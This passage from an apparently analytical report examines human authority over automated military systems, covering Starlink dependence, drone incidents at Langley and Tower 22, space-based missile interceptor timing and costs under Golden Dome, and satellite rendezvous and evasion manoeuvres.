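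Public ownership of a satellite network would remove a company's veto over its use but not the government's. The US government cut off some intelligence to Ukraine in early 2025 without any help from SpaceX. The European Union is planning its own network, IRIS², but does not expect full service until about 2030. China's largest network, Guowang, belongs to a state company, which is less likely than a private owner to defy the government. There is little public evidence of how Chinese forces use Guowang or which headquarters controls their access.

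Ukraine could also reduce its dependence by building drones that need no link. If an interceptor's software can follow a Shahed with its own camera, the pilot can hand over the last part of the chase to the software, and the speed limit no longer matters. Nobody outside Ukraine could then stop the interceptor, but the pilot might not be able to either.

### Langley and Tower 22

More and better-connected sensors do not help if nobody is allowed to act on what they detect. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Base personnel detected them but could not determine their purpose, and according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, no one had the authority to act. American law allows the military to bring down drones over its domestic bases only in limited circumstances, and a missed shot or falling wreckage could have hit nearby towns.

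With a better network, sensors might have traced the drones to their operators. Police could then have made arrests, and commanders might have learned whether the flights were a threat. But if the drones' purpose had stayed unclear, the base commander would have faced the same legal limits even with perfect tracking.

Troops in a conflict zone may defend themselves, so authority was not the main obstacle at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone arrived as an American drone was returning to base. No one fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. Gopalaswamy and Dant classify this as a failure to tell friend from enemy, although some early press accounts suggested that the drone had flown too low for the base's sensors to detect it. Either way, advance permission to shoot would have made no difference unless the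 soldiers knew they had a target, and firing at every approaching drone would have destroyed their own.

### Advance delegation in nuclear air defence

One remedy for a case like Langley is to delegate authority before anything appears on radar. The United States did this with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when its fighters carried the Genie, an unguided rocket with a nuclear warhead, to destroy Soviet bombers over or near North America. Otherwise, the bombers might have reached their targets before anyone could contact the president.

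Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that in 1956 President Eisenhower approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons for air defence. The approval covered the United States and the approaches to it, and commanders could rely on it when they had no time to get a decision from the president. Controllers on the ground tracked each aircraft, decided whether it met the criteria for being hostile and guided fighter pilots towards it. From 1958 they did this through SAGE, a network of radars and computers that was a forerunner of today's military networks.

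Those conditions of place, target and time resemble the ones a commander might now build into an armed satellite. But a person judged whether the earlier conditions applied, and several people could have doubts before a pilot fired.

Even so, the arrangement was dangerous because it left people able to fire weapons they had no authority to fire. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Far East, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the heightened alert. None of their pilots fired these missiles, but the political scientist Scott Sagan showed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that they were physically able to do so without anyone else's consent.

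From the early 1960s, the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, known as permissive action links. A crew could not use a locked weapon until a higher headquarters sent the code, so if the connection broke first, the crew could not fire. Engineers had built part of the control over the weapons' use into the weapons themselves, which complicates Gopalaswamy and Dant's claim that nuclear command settled its questions of authority "through doctrine and law, not software".

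Gopalaswamy and Dant prefer a more recent model, Israel's Home Front Command, which can issue a public warning within seconds of a radar detection, without a person in the chain. Its staff wrote the rules in advance and have tested them against thousands of real launches. This is good evidence that advance rules can work at high speed, but weaker evidence for delegating the use of force, because a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes and a false shot may kill them.

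### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Armed forces also have to decide which headquarters writes such rules for unmanned systems. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Pentagon officials had already been planning. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. It does not exist yet and still needs an act of Congress.

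A team called Project Agincourt is to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command until the command's planned start in October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team. They are to test a way of buying equipment in which front-line units work directly with companies and have more say over money. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the Pentagon's request for drone and counter-drone technology at $74 billion.

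Hegseth said the command would have "service-like authorities". Normally the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands direct them in operations. Special Operations Command is the closest precedent for combining these roles. It buys some of its own equipment and trains its own troops, but usually hands them to a regional commander for a mission.

| Decision | Who would probably make it if the new command follows that precedent |
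|---|---|
| Which drones and software to buy | Autonomous Warfare Command, alongside the services |
| How to train crews and test new tactics | Autonomous Warfare Command and its service components |
| Whether to attack a particular target | The regional commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority |
| Who gets time on military satellites | Space Command and the Space Force, as now |

Nobody has confirmed this division. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a focus on advancing autonomous and robotic systems across the services, which is closer to supplying weapons than to firing them. But a headquarters that chooses the software also largely decides what it does when a link fails or two units want the same drone, so it could influence thousands of engagements without ordering any of them.

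Suppliers will also have some influence over what the Pentagon wants. In the same speech, two weeks before Ukraine's drones lost their connections, Hegseth named Musk a co-director of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, along with Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House.

### Records and remote vetoes

Networks can also make it easier to hold people to account and to stop a mistaken attack. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The aircraft's equipment for sending video and receiving electronic messages had failed during the flight. With a working link, someone at headquarters might have recognised the building.

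A link alone might not have prevented the strike on the hospital. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said that the crew had reported the target's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. The staff there had access to a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but did not notice that the coordinates matched. Software could have compared the coordinates with the list in a fraction of a second and withheld permission to fire until a person had reviewed the match. The same kind of check might have saved the team near Kandahar in 2001, if the network had contained the team's position.

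This is a good argument for connecting weapons to a network, provided the list is accurate and the weapon cannot fire until the check is complete. An enemy can defeat the veto of a human on the loop by jamming the link. If the weapon needs approval from a human in the loop, jamming stops it from firing, and commanders will be tempted to drop the requirement when they most want to shoot.

Records are useful even when nobody intervenes in time. A network can log who received a picture, which rule applied and who approved the attack, whereas a conversation over a field radio may leave no trace. SpaceX probably has a log of who changed the settings for Ukraine's terminals and when, which could settle much of the dispute. But any such log belongs to the company, and in November the senators had to ask Musk not to destroy it.

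## Missile interceptors in orbit and the time left for a human decision

A space-based interceptor is a missile, carried on a satellite, that destroys another missile in flight by ramming it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to develop large numbers of them, and they became the most disputed part of the Golden Dome programme. They would attack long-range missiles in the boost phase, while the engines are still burning. A satellite network can alert an officer to a launch almost at once, but the boost phase is so short that the officer may have no time to respond.

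The boost phase of an intercontinental missile lasts about three minutes, according to the physicist Lamb in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026). The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in about 30 seconds.

A burning missile makes a good target. Its exhaust is bright, its body is large, and one hit can destroy all its warheads before they separate. Later, the defence has to find a small, cold warhead that may be travelling among decoys. But interceptors on land or at sea are usually too far away to reach a missile in its first three minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* puts the intercept points for North Korean missiles, the easiest case, more than 500 km from any likely base. Many Russian and Chinese missiles are much deeper inland, so supporters of boost-phase defence against those two countries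 want interceptors in orbit, as a speaker explained in CSIS's *What is the ‘Iron Dome for America’?*

The Pentagon is also exploring orbital interceptors that would attack missiles during their long coast through space, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. An officer could have several minutes to approve such a shot.

### From launch to impact

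Suppose that a solid-fuel missile takes off under cloud and burns for 180 seconds.

| Seconds after launch | Missile | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes off | Infrared satellites cannot yet see it through the cloud |
| 30 | Climbs out of the cloud at about 7 km | Satellites detect the hot exhaust |
| 30–45 | Tips over towards its target | Computers work out its course, choose an interceptor and calculate where to aim |
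| 45 | Keeps accelerating | The interceptor fires, unless a person has to approve the shot |
| 45–180 | Reaches 6 to 7 km a second | The interceptor flies towards the missile |
| 180 | Engines stop | Last moment for a boost-phase hit |

The times for detection and tracking come from a 2003 study by the American Physical Society. Aaron Stein, Jeffrey Lewis and Sam Lair summarise it in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. A 2004 Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study of boost-phase defence allowed about 60 seconds for the same steps.

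Tracking a missile takes time. An infrared camera measures its direction but not its distance, so at least two satellites usually have to observe it. The missile also goes almost straight up at first. CBO calculated that after 30 seconds a liquid-fuel missile is 3 km high but has moved only 0.6 km towards its target. If the defence fires before the missile has tipped over, the software can only estimate its course, and the missile can still manoeuvre out of the way.

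CBO's 60 seconds included no time for a decision. Its analysts thought the system would probably have to work automatically, because even an officer with more time would have little extra information. Commanders would decide in advance, for example, that any ballistic missile from a certain area counts as a threat. CBO called giving a computer the authority to fire at a target over a foreign country "an important policy issue".

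Such a rule would also cover a harmless satellite launcher unless someone had listed it as an exception. A 30-second pause for approval might let an officer catch that mistake, but it is too short to find and brief a president. The person approving would almost certainly be a duty officer with delegated authority.

Stein and colleagues point out that if an interceptor hits a missile near the end of its burn, the warhead may survive, fall short of its target and explode in an allied country on the flight path. To prevent this, the interceptor usually has to arrive several seconds to several tens of seconds before burnout, which leaves even less time for a decision.

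### The price of a 30-second pause

The distance an interceptor can cover in time is roughly

reach = speed × (burn time − detection time − decision time)

where detection time includes tracking. In the example above, an interceptor that flies at 4 km a second has 135 seconds, so its reach is 540 km. If an officer takes 30 seconds to decide, it has 105 seconds and a reach of 420 km.

The area each interceptor covers is proportional to the square of its reach. That area falls by about 40%, so the defence needs (540/420)², or about 1.65, times as many satellites to cover the same ground.

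A simple formula gives the size of the constellation:

N = M × 4R² sin L / reach²

Here M is the number of missiles launched together, R is the Earth's radius and L is the highest latitude the satellites have to cover. The term 4R²/reach² is the Earth's surface area divided by the area one interceptor covers. The factor sin L accounts for the satellites not passing over the regions nearest the poles. For a single missile launched from northern North Korea, at 43 degrees latitude, the formula gives about 380 satellites without the pause and 630 with it to keep an average of one interceptor within reach.

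Most of the model's omissions favour the defence. It assumes that the interceptor reaches full speed immediately. In 2004, CBO assumed that a 4 km/s interceptor would accelerate at 15 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, the interceptor takes 27 seconds to reach full speed, which reduces its reach by 54 km. The pause then requires 76% more satellites instead of 65%. The model also ignores misses, the margin needed before burnout, and the distance the interceptor has to descend from its orbit. However, satellites could detect a launch on a clear night in less than the assumed 45 seconds, which would help the defence.

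Stein and colleagues used a version of this formula that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. They calculated how many interceptors the United States would need if it fired them 15, 30 or 45 seconds after a missile launch. The following figures assume an interceptor speed of 4 km/s and one interceptor within reach of each missile.

| Missiles launched together | Burn time | Interceptors if firing takes 15 s | Interceptors if firing takes 45 s | Increase |
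|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mobile North Korean missiles of a hypothetical fast-burning type | 100 s | 3,830 | 9,141 | 139% |
| 110 Chinese missiles in one silo field | 190 s | 22,985 | 33,007 | 44% |
| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles | 245 s, plus 100 s to release warheads | 2,420 | 2,906 | 20% |

A 30-second delay matters most against missiles that burn quickly. The Sarmat figures look low partly because a hit up to 100 seconds after burnout counts as a success, although the missile may have released most of its warheads by then. Against the Chinese silos, the delay raises the initial cost from $99 billion to $142 billion, an increase of about $1.4 billion for each second.

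These firing times include both detection and decision, so better sensors could leave more time for human judgment. If engineers cut detection and tracking from 45 seconds to 15, an officer could have the other 30 seconds to decide without reducing the interceptors' reach. The Pentagon could instead use the saved time to buy fewer satellites, leaving the officer no extra time.

Designers might avoid the pause by having the system fire at once and letting an officer cancel the attack during the flight. In the example, the most distant interceptor takes 135 seconds to arrive, so the officer would have longer to decide than in the original arrangement. But each false alarm would use up an interceptor, and the officer would be on the loop, able to cancel an attack, rather than in the loop, where the system needs approval to fire. If the connection failed, the interceptor would continue towards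 the target.

### The Congressional Budget Office's constellation

The Pentagon has not published a design for Golden Dome, so CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a hypothetical system with the capabilities that Trump's order called for. The estimate is about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and the interceptors in orbit account for about 60% of that.

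This layer has 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. If each missile needs two shots, 20 interceptors, or one in 390, must be close enough to the launch at any moment. The rest are over oceans or other countries, or too far away to arrive in time.

The satellites must orbit low, at 300 to 500 km, to reach a missile during its boost phase. The thin air at that height slows them, so each lasts only about five years. TWZ quotes the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites, at an average of $22 million each.

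CBO did not state how quickly its interceptors would fire. Stein and colleagues infer from the numbers that it assumed about 15 seconds, which would leave "functionally no decision time". If they are right and the missiles burn for 180 seconds, adding 30 seconds for a human decision would raise the number of satellites needed from 7,800 to about 11,700. If costs rose in proportion, the interceptor layer would cost about $370 billion more over 20 years.

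CBO specified that each layer in the design could operate independently if it lost contact with national command and control. For the layer in orbit, that means either that officers elsewhere can still reach the satellites or that the satellites have permission to fire without them. An attacker who jammed the right links could therefore remove national commanders from the decision without preventing the satellites from firing.

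Estimates are lower for smaller tasks. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute calculated that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth, enough to defend against a single missile, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*.

### Choosing which interceptor attacks which missile

If an enemy launches several missiles, the defence also has to match interceptors to them. Operations researchers call this the weapon–target assignment problem. The aim is to minimise the expected loss:

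Σ_j V_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

V_j is the value the defender would lose if missile j got through, and p_ij is the probability that interceptor i destroys it. The variable x_ij is 1 if interceptor i attacks missile j and 0 otherwise, and each interceptor can attack only one missile. The product is the probability that every interceptor sent against a missile fails. The expected loss is this probability multiplied by V_j and summed over all missiles.

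Suppose two missiles, A and B, are rising and two interceptors are available. Interceptor 1 has an 80% chance of destroying A or a 70% chance of destroying B. Interceptor 2 has a 60% chance against A and cannot reach B.

| Plan | Expected loss if A and B are each worth 10 | Expected loss if A is worth 10 and B is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both interceptors attack A | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Interceptor 1 attacks B, interceptor 2 attacks A | 7.0 | 5.2 |

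If the missiles threaten equal losses, interceptor 1 should attack B, even though it has a better chance against A. If B threatens a much smaller loss, the best plan is to use both interceptors on A and let B through. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and the plan changes only because somebody gave a lower value to whatever B might hit.

In the boost phase, that value is partly a guess, because a missile that has just tipped over could be heading for any of several cities or military bases. The software might have to rely on the type of missile or its launch site. Someone also has to decide how many interceptors to save for a second wave.

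If each of 20 interceptors can attack any of ten missiles or hold fire, there are 11²⁰ possible plans, or nearly 700 billion billion. Computers can find a good plan in a fraction of a second without trying them all. An officer could not check the result in the time available, since changing one pairing may make others worse. The satellites also need a shared plan, because two that chose targets separately might attack the same missile.

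A large attack could involve hundreds of launches. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that the software would also have to separate missiles from decoys and debris, and leave some missiles for later defence layers. They see no time for a human decision on each shot. People can still set the values, the reserve and the areas where the system may fire, but only before the launch.

### Who decides that the threat has grown

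General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said on 14 September 2026 that a person could approve every shot in peacetime, which he called "100% human-in-the-loop". He said that the military could automate more of the system as the threat increased.

Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks quickly enough. They object that Guetlein described a slider but did not say who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which targets the system would then attack or refuse to attack by itself. They also ask what happens if debris looks like a launch or an enemy learns what moves the slider.

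A surprise attack would begin with the system at its peacetime setting. Suppose the Pentagon builds a constellation that has 20 interceptors within reach when it fires automatically, as in the 4 km/s example. A 30-second pause for approval reduces that to about 12, enough to fire two at each of six missiles instead of ten. If the pause makes the peacetime defence too weak, the Pentagon has to buy more satellites or leave automatic firing on all the time.

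The president could order automatic firing at the start of a crisis, perhaps days before any launch, when advisers would still have time to debate the decision. But while in force, the order would apply to every launch, including harmless ones. Giving the choice to a military commander would make the switch to automatic firing faster and let the commander limit it to one region, such as the area around a North Korean missile base.

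Software could also move the slider by itself, for example after detecting three launches within a minute. A person would have written that rule, but nobody would judge at the time whether the threat had really grown. Even Eisenhower's advance approval for nuclear air defence left controllers and pilots to judge whether its conditions were met.

An automatic rule is also open to deception. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could regularly launch research rockets whose exhaust looked like that of a DF-31 nuclear missile. A system set to fire within 15 seconds might use up interceptors on them. An officer who had seen the same thing the week before might hold fire, but a real missile among the research rockets would then be more likely to get through.

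Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to write and rehearse the rules before it fields the first interceptor. Their proposal would make the delegation explicit and record who approved it. It would not give people time to decide during the boost phase, and rules that worked in every rehearsal might still not cover an unusual launch.

### The FPRI critique

Stein and colleagues conclude that interceptors in orbit would be an expensive and brittle defence. The size of the constellation needed depends heavily on the burn time of the enemy's missiles, which the enemy can change.

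The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could finish its burn in 100 seconds if it weighed only 5% more. A study from the 1980s reportedly found that a 60-second burn was possible while reducing the payload by less than 20%. If detection and tracking take 45 seconds, an interceptor travelling at 4 km/s can cover 220 km before a 100-second burn ends. Adding 30 seconds for a human decision reduces that distance to 100 km and requires almost five times as many satellites. If the missile burned for only 60 seconds, the decision would end 15 seconds after the engines had stopped.

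An enemy could therefore take away the time for human approval by building faster-burning missiles. The defender would then have to automate the decision or give up on stopping those missiles in the boost phase. Developing such missiles would take years and reduce their payload somewhat, but Russia's Topol-M already reportedly burns much faster than the older Topol, which burns for about 186 seconds.

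An enemy could also use up the interceptors by launching cheap unarmed missiles along with armed ones. Or it could fire from a silo field first, wait for nearby satellites to use their interceptors, and then launch mobile missiles through the gap. CBO calculated in 2004 that other satellites would move into position in about ten minutes, so the mobile missiles would have to launch quickly. In 2017 Russia tested an arrangement in which each warhead has its own small rocket to steer it after the missile burns out. An interceptor that arrived after those rockets had separated could destroy only one warhead.

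The enemy might also attack the satellites, whose orbits are predictable. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors. China and Russia have tested weapons that can hit satellites from the ground, though those probably cost much more than the ones in the study.

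Some of the report's cost figures may be unreliable. The text gives an initial cost of about $4 billion for a constellation with two interceptors for each Sarmat missile, but the report's table gives $11.4 billion for half as many interceptors.

The report also assumes that each interceptor costs only $1.3 million, which it calls unlikely, but that launch costs about $4,200 per kilogram. CBO assumed $22 million per satellite and only $500 per kilogram for launch. At CBO's price per satellite, the 27,319 interceptors that Stein and colleagues calculated for the Chinese silos, with 30 seconds to fire, would cost about $600 billion instead of $118 billion. The size of the constellation is more certain than its price because it depends mostly on orbits and burn times.

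### What supporters answer

Guetlein rejected CBO's estimate. "They're not estimating what we're building," he said, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. He argued that CBO had not consulted his office and had based its estimate on early-2000s technology meant for defending limited areas. The Pentagon puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years.

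Nobody outside the programme can check his reply fully, because the design is secret. New technology could make each satellite much cheaper, and faster interceptors would reduce the number needed. But satellites still move around the Earth, and there is no more time to intercept a missile with a three-minute burn than there was in 2004. A much smaller constellation with similar interceptors would either stop fewer missiles or leave gaps in coverage.

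Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had assumed the number and types of interceptors, and he credited its analysts with admitting that they do not know the programme's real cost. He added that no air defence can protect the whole country all the time. On that view, a system that stopped a few North Korean missiles could be worth having even if Russia could overwhelm it. CBO also expected a large Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the 7,800 satellites it assumed, so the two sides disagree less about what the defence could stop than about whether it is worth the money.

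The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* supports a layer in orbit because missile threats are growing. Gopalaswamy and Dant also call Golden Dome "the right program" and think only interceptors in orbit can attack early enough to matter. If a missile is destroyed early, later layers don't have to find its warheads among decoys. That benefit depends on how many missiles the first layer stops, and cheap unarmed missiles could also use up that layer's interceptors.

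General Chance Saltzman, while head of the Space Force, said he was "pretty convinced" that American industry could solve the technical problems. But Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say* reports that Michael Griffin, a former head of Pentagon research, and another former Trump official doubted that boost-phase defence from space was even physically possible. They spoke at an event held by a group that promotes missile defence.

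In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kg each, for about $25 billion. The physicist David Wright thinks these satellites are far too light. Using Wright's method, Stein and colleagues calculated that a satellite with a 4 km/s interceptor would weigh 715 kg. The part that hits the missile would alone weigh 95 kg with its fuel, more than any of the satellites Booz Allen proposed.

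### Awards and current status

By spring 2026 the Space Force had awarded 20 agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion, to 12 companies for work on prototype interceptors. The companies include Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Anduril and Booz Allen Hamilton. A separate Missile Defense Agency contract, SHIELD, allows more than 2,400 companies to compete for work worth up to $151 billion over ten years, but does not guarantee any of them an order.

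The Pentagon wants to demonstrate an interceptor linked to the rest of Golden Dome by 2028. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Scientific American that she expects a test mainly so that officials can "say we checked that box." Hitting one missile with one interceptor would be a technical achievement, because the interceptor would have to find and strike an accelerating target from orbit. To test the control plan, the Pentagon would also need to launch several targets, including a harmless rocket, and run the trial with and without human approval.

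Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from the late 1980s for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, failed a test in 1992, and the US government cancelled it the following year. In 2007 the Missile Defense Agency launched a satellite called NFIRE to study missiles while their engines burned. The agency had dropped a plan to fire a small projectile from the satellite after critics called it a step towards weapons in space. Scientific American reported in its September 2026 issue that the United States had still never put an interceptor in orbit.

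Guetlein has told Congress that Golden Dome may not include interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon will not pursue them unless they are affordable and companies can build them in large numbers, and he said CBO's estimate did not meet the programme's cost targets, which he has not published. Congress had set aside close to $24 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal year 2026, according to the Heritage Foundation, but in October Gopalaswamy and Dant reported the programme's warning that a budget impasse for 2027 could halt its work.

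## Satellites that manoeuvre or fight between contacts with the ground

People have too little time to approve each shot at a rising missile. Controllers of most other satellites may have enough time to approve an action but be unable to contact the satellite. A satellite at 550 km circles the Earth in about 96 minutes and is above one ground station's horizon for at most about 12 of them. Even if it passed over the station on every orbit, its controllers would be out of contact for about 84 minutes at a time. The Earth also turns 24 degrees during each orbit, so the satellite comes within range of a station in Europe or the United States on only a few of its 15 daily orbits, and the longest gap between contacts can be many hours.

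### Contact gaps and jamming

Controllers cover these gaps by uploading a schedule of timed commands, often for a day or more ahead. They cannot predict faults, so satellites also have a safe mode. If the on-board software detects a problem such as a draining battery, it turns the solar panels towards the Sun, switches off most of the equipment and waits for instructions.

Safe mode is a poor response to a threat because the satellite stops working and stays on a predictable path. During an 84-minute gap, another satellite approaching at only 1 m/s would get 5 km closer. Ground radars might detect the approach, but the controllers could not order their satellite to move until its next pass.

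More ground stations shorten the gaps between contacts, and crosslinks can nearly eliminate them by relaying commands through neighbouring satellites in under a second. Geostationary satellites have no such gaps because they stay in view of the same station. The need for on-board autonomy is therefore greatest on low-orbit satellites without crosslinks.

Jamming can interrupt a satellite's contact with its controllers. If the satellite's antenna receives equally well from both directions, a jammer 1 km away needs only a millionth of the power of a ground station 1,000 km away to produce an equally strong signal at the receiver. Military satellites use directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency to make jamming harder. Laser links between satellites are harder to jam than radio links, but a satellite that tumbles or turns suddenly can lose its aim and break the link. Controllers may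 therefore lose contact just when another satellite has come close.

### Collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is the most heavily automated manoeuvre. Starlink satellites receive the predicted paths of other objects from the ground, calculate the risk of a collision and move if it exceeds a threshold that SpaceX has set at about three in ten million. Many other operators act at one in 10,000. Nobody approves each Starlink move. SpaceX reported about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or nearly 800 a day.

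Most of those other operators still have a person in the loop. An analyst checks the warning, and controllers send the command during a pass. They can usually afford to wait because a small push made early has a large effect. Several orbits after a push along its path, a satellite has drifted from where it would have been by roughly

drift = 3 × change in speed × time

The factor of 3 arises because the push also changes how long each orbit takes. A push of 1 cm/s 12 hours ahead moves the satellite about 1.3 km, compared with only a few metres if the push comes ten minutes ahead. Warnings often arrive days in advance, so the main reason to automate is the number of manoeuvres rather than the gap between contacts.

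Relying on human operators also carries risks. In 2019 the European Space Agency moved one of its satellites to avoid a Starlink satellite after a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept a warning from reaching the operator on duty. But a satellite that moves by itself is harder for everyone else to predict. China told the United Nations in 2021 that its crewed space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites, one of which was manoeuvring continuously in a way its controllers could not predict. The United States replied that the risk had been too low to require a warning.

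NASA and SpaceX began testing software in 2024 that would automatically determine which of two satellites with different owners should move. The software depends on both owners sharing their plans, which rival armed forces are unlikely to do.

### Close approach

Engineers call a deliberate close approach a rendezvous and proximity operation. On-board software usually steers the satellite in the last stretch, because it has to measure the distance and correct the course many times a minute. Controllers typically bring the satellite in by stages and approve each stage before the next begins.

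In 2005, NASA sent its DART spacecraft to approach an old American communications satellite autonomously, and controllers had no means of sending it commands. DART miscalculated its position, used too much fuel and bumped into the satellite, but neither spacecraft was seriously damaged. Navigation has improved greatly since then, but a software error like DART's could have looked to the satellite's owner like an attempt to ram it.

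China now practises such approaches often. A Space Force general accused it of "dogfighting" in orbit after five Chinese satellites manoeuvred together in 2024 (Albon, 2025, *China demonstrated ‘satellite dogfighting,’ Space Force general says*). The comparison with fighter aircraft is misleading, because a satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.6 km/s and turning its path by a single degree requires a velocity change of some 130 m/s, more than many satellites can achieve in their lifetime. Satellites that meet have usually spent days or weeks adjusting their orbits first.

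In June 2026 an unmanned Chinese spaceplane released a small satellite that looped around another Chinese satellite and headed back, according to The Straits Times' *US, China arm for space warfare* (2026), a Reuters report. By 25 November, two other Chinese satellites, Shiyan-32 02 and 03, had moved into nearly identical low orbits and stayed close together. According to Integrity Flash's *China Practices Sustained Rendezvous Operations in a Starlink-Dominated Orbit* (2026), this is more significant than a brief flyby because a satellite that can stay close to another can inspect, shadow, repair or attack it.

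The United States also manoeuvres military satellites close to others. In September 2025, American personnel in Colorado directed one close to a British satellite while a Chinese satellite, Shiyan 12-01, passed about 83 km below. Experts told Reuters that the manoeuvre looked like a signal to Beijing. A year later, US Space Command, which directs American military operations in space, held Apollo Maneuvers, its first exercise with satellites manoeuvring under simulated threat (Tingley, 2026, *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space*).

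These cases are better evidence of skill than of autonomy, because outside observers can track where a satellite went but rarely know whether its software or a controller planned the move. Civilian researchers publish more detail. In October 2025 a team at the University of Würzburg let a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, turn a small satellite to face a chosen direction. The network controlled only where the satellite pointed, which is much less than software would need to do to pursue another spacecraft.

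### Evading a pursuer

In the clearest recent case of one country's satellite pursuing another's, Russia's military satellite Cosmos 2612 began a series of manoeuvres on 30 September 2026 to match the orbit of ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite registered in the United States. Ukraine probably uses ICEYE-X36's images. David (2026) reports in *Russia’s “Cat-and-Mouse” Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite* that the Dutch satellite tracker Marco Langbroek called the approach "completely non-consensual" and wondered whether he was watching preparations for the first real attack on a satellite in orbit.

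Nobody outside the two operators can say exactly how close the satellites came on 17 October. One tracking service calculated 26 m, according to The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026). Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) put the distance at perhaps a few hundred metres, and a photograph from another satellite shows them just over 1 km apart. Jewett's *Russian Satellite Maneuvered Within ‘Extreme Proximity’ of Iceye Satellite, LeoLabs Reports* (2026) reported that LeoLabs, a tracking company, concluded the approach was deliberate.

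Space Scout also called it the first known close rendezvous without the consent of the target's owner. That is an overstatement, because Russian and American satellites have approached other countries' satellites in geostationary orbit for years.

Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred again on 18 October. Langbroek thought it might be leaving or preparing to come back. Wall (2026), in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft*, quoted a less alarming view, that Russia was showing off its "military prowess" in a way Ukraine could not answer. ICEYE told David that it was tracking the situation closely.

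A satellite can evade an approach if it has fuel and its controllers notice in time. In early 2022 an American inspection satellite approached Shiyan 12-01 and its companion in geostationary orbit. The two Chinese satellites moved off in opposite directions, and one moved to a position with a well-lit view of the American satellite. Trackers could not tell who or what had ordered the move, but Chinese controllers would have had time to order it themselves.

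There is little public evidence of any satellite in service that evades a pursuer without an order from the ground. Existing collision-avoidance software would need some changes to do this, because it assumes that the other object will keep to its predicted path, whereas a pursuer can change course to follow.

Each escape also uses fuel and working time. If a satellite can change its speed by a total of 100 m/s and uses 2 m/s on each escape and return, it can escape 50 times. The pursuer uses fuel too, but it can choose when to approach. Russia might gain as much by making a radar satellite move away just before it was due to image a convoy as by damaging the satellite. ICEYE has a large fleet, so it can manage without one satellite for a day more easily than an owner with only two or three.

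### Acknowledged American weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons capable of defending the joint force". No American official had said publicly before that the country had weapons in orbit. In 2021 General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly planned to reveal a secret weapon in orbit but did not, according to Popular Science's *This space-based weapon remains in the dark—for now* (2021).

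*There are American weapons in space* (Demarest, 2026) reports that Meink would not describe the weapons' capabilities, give their number or say whether they had been tested. He also did not reveal their type or when they were launched, according to *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026).

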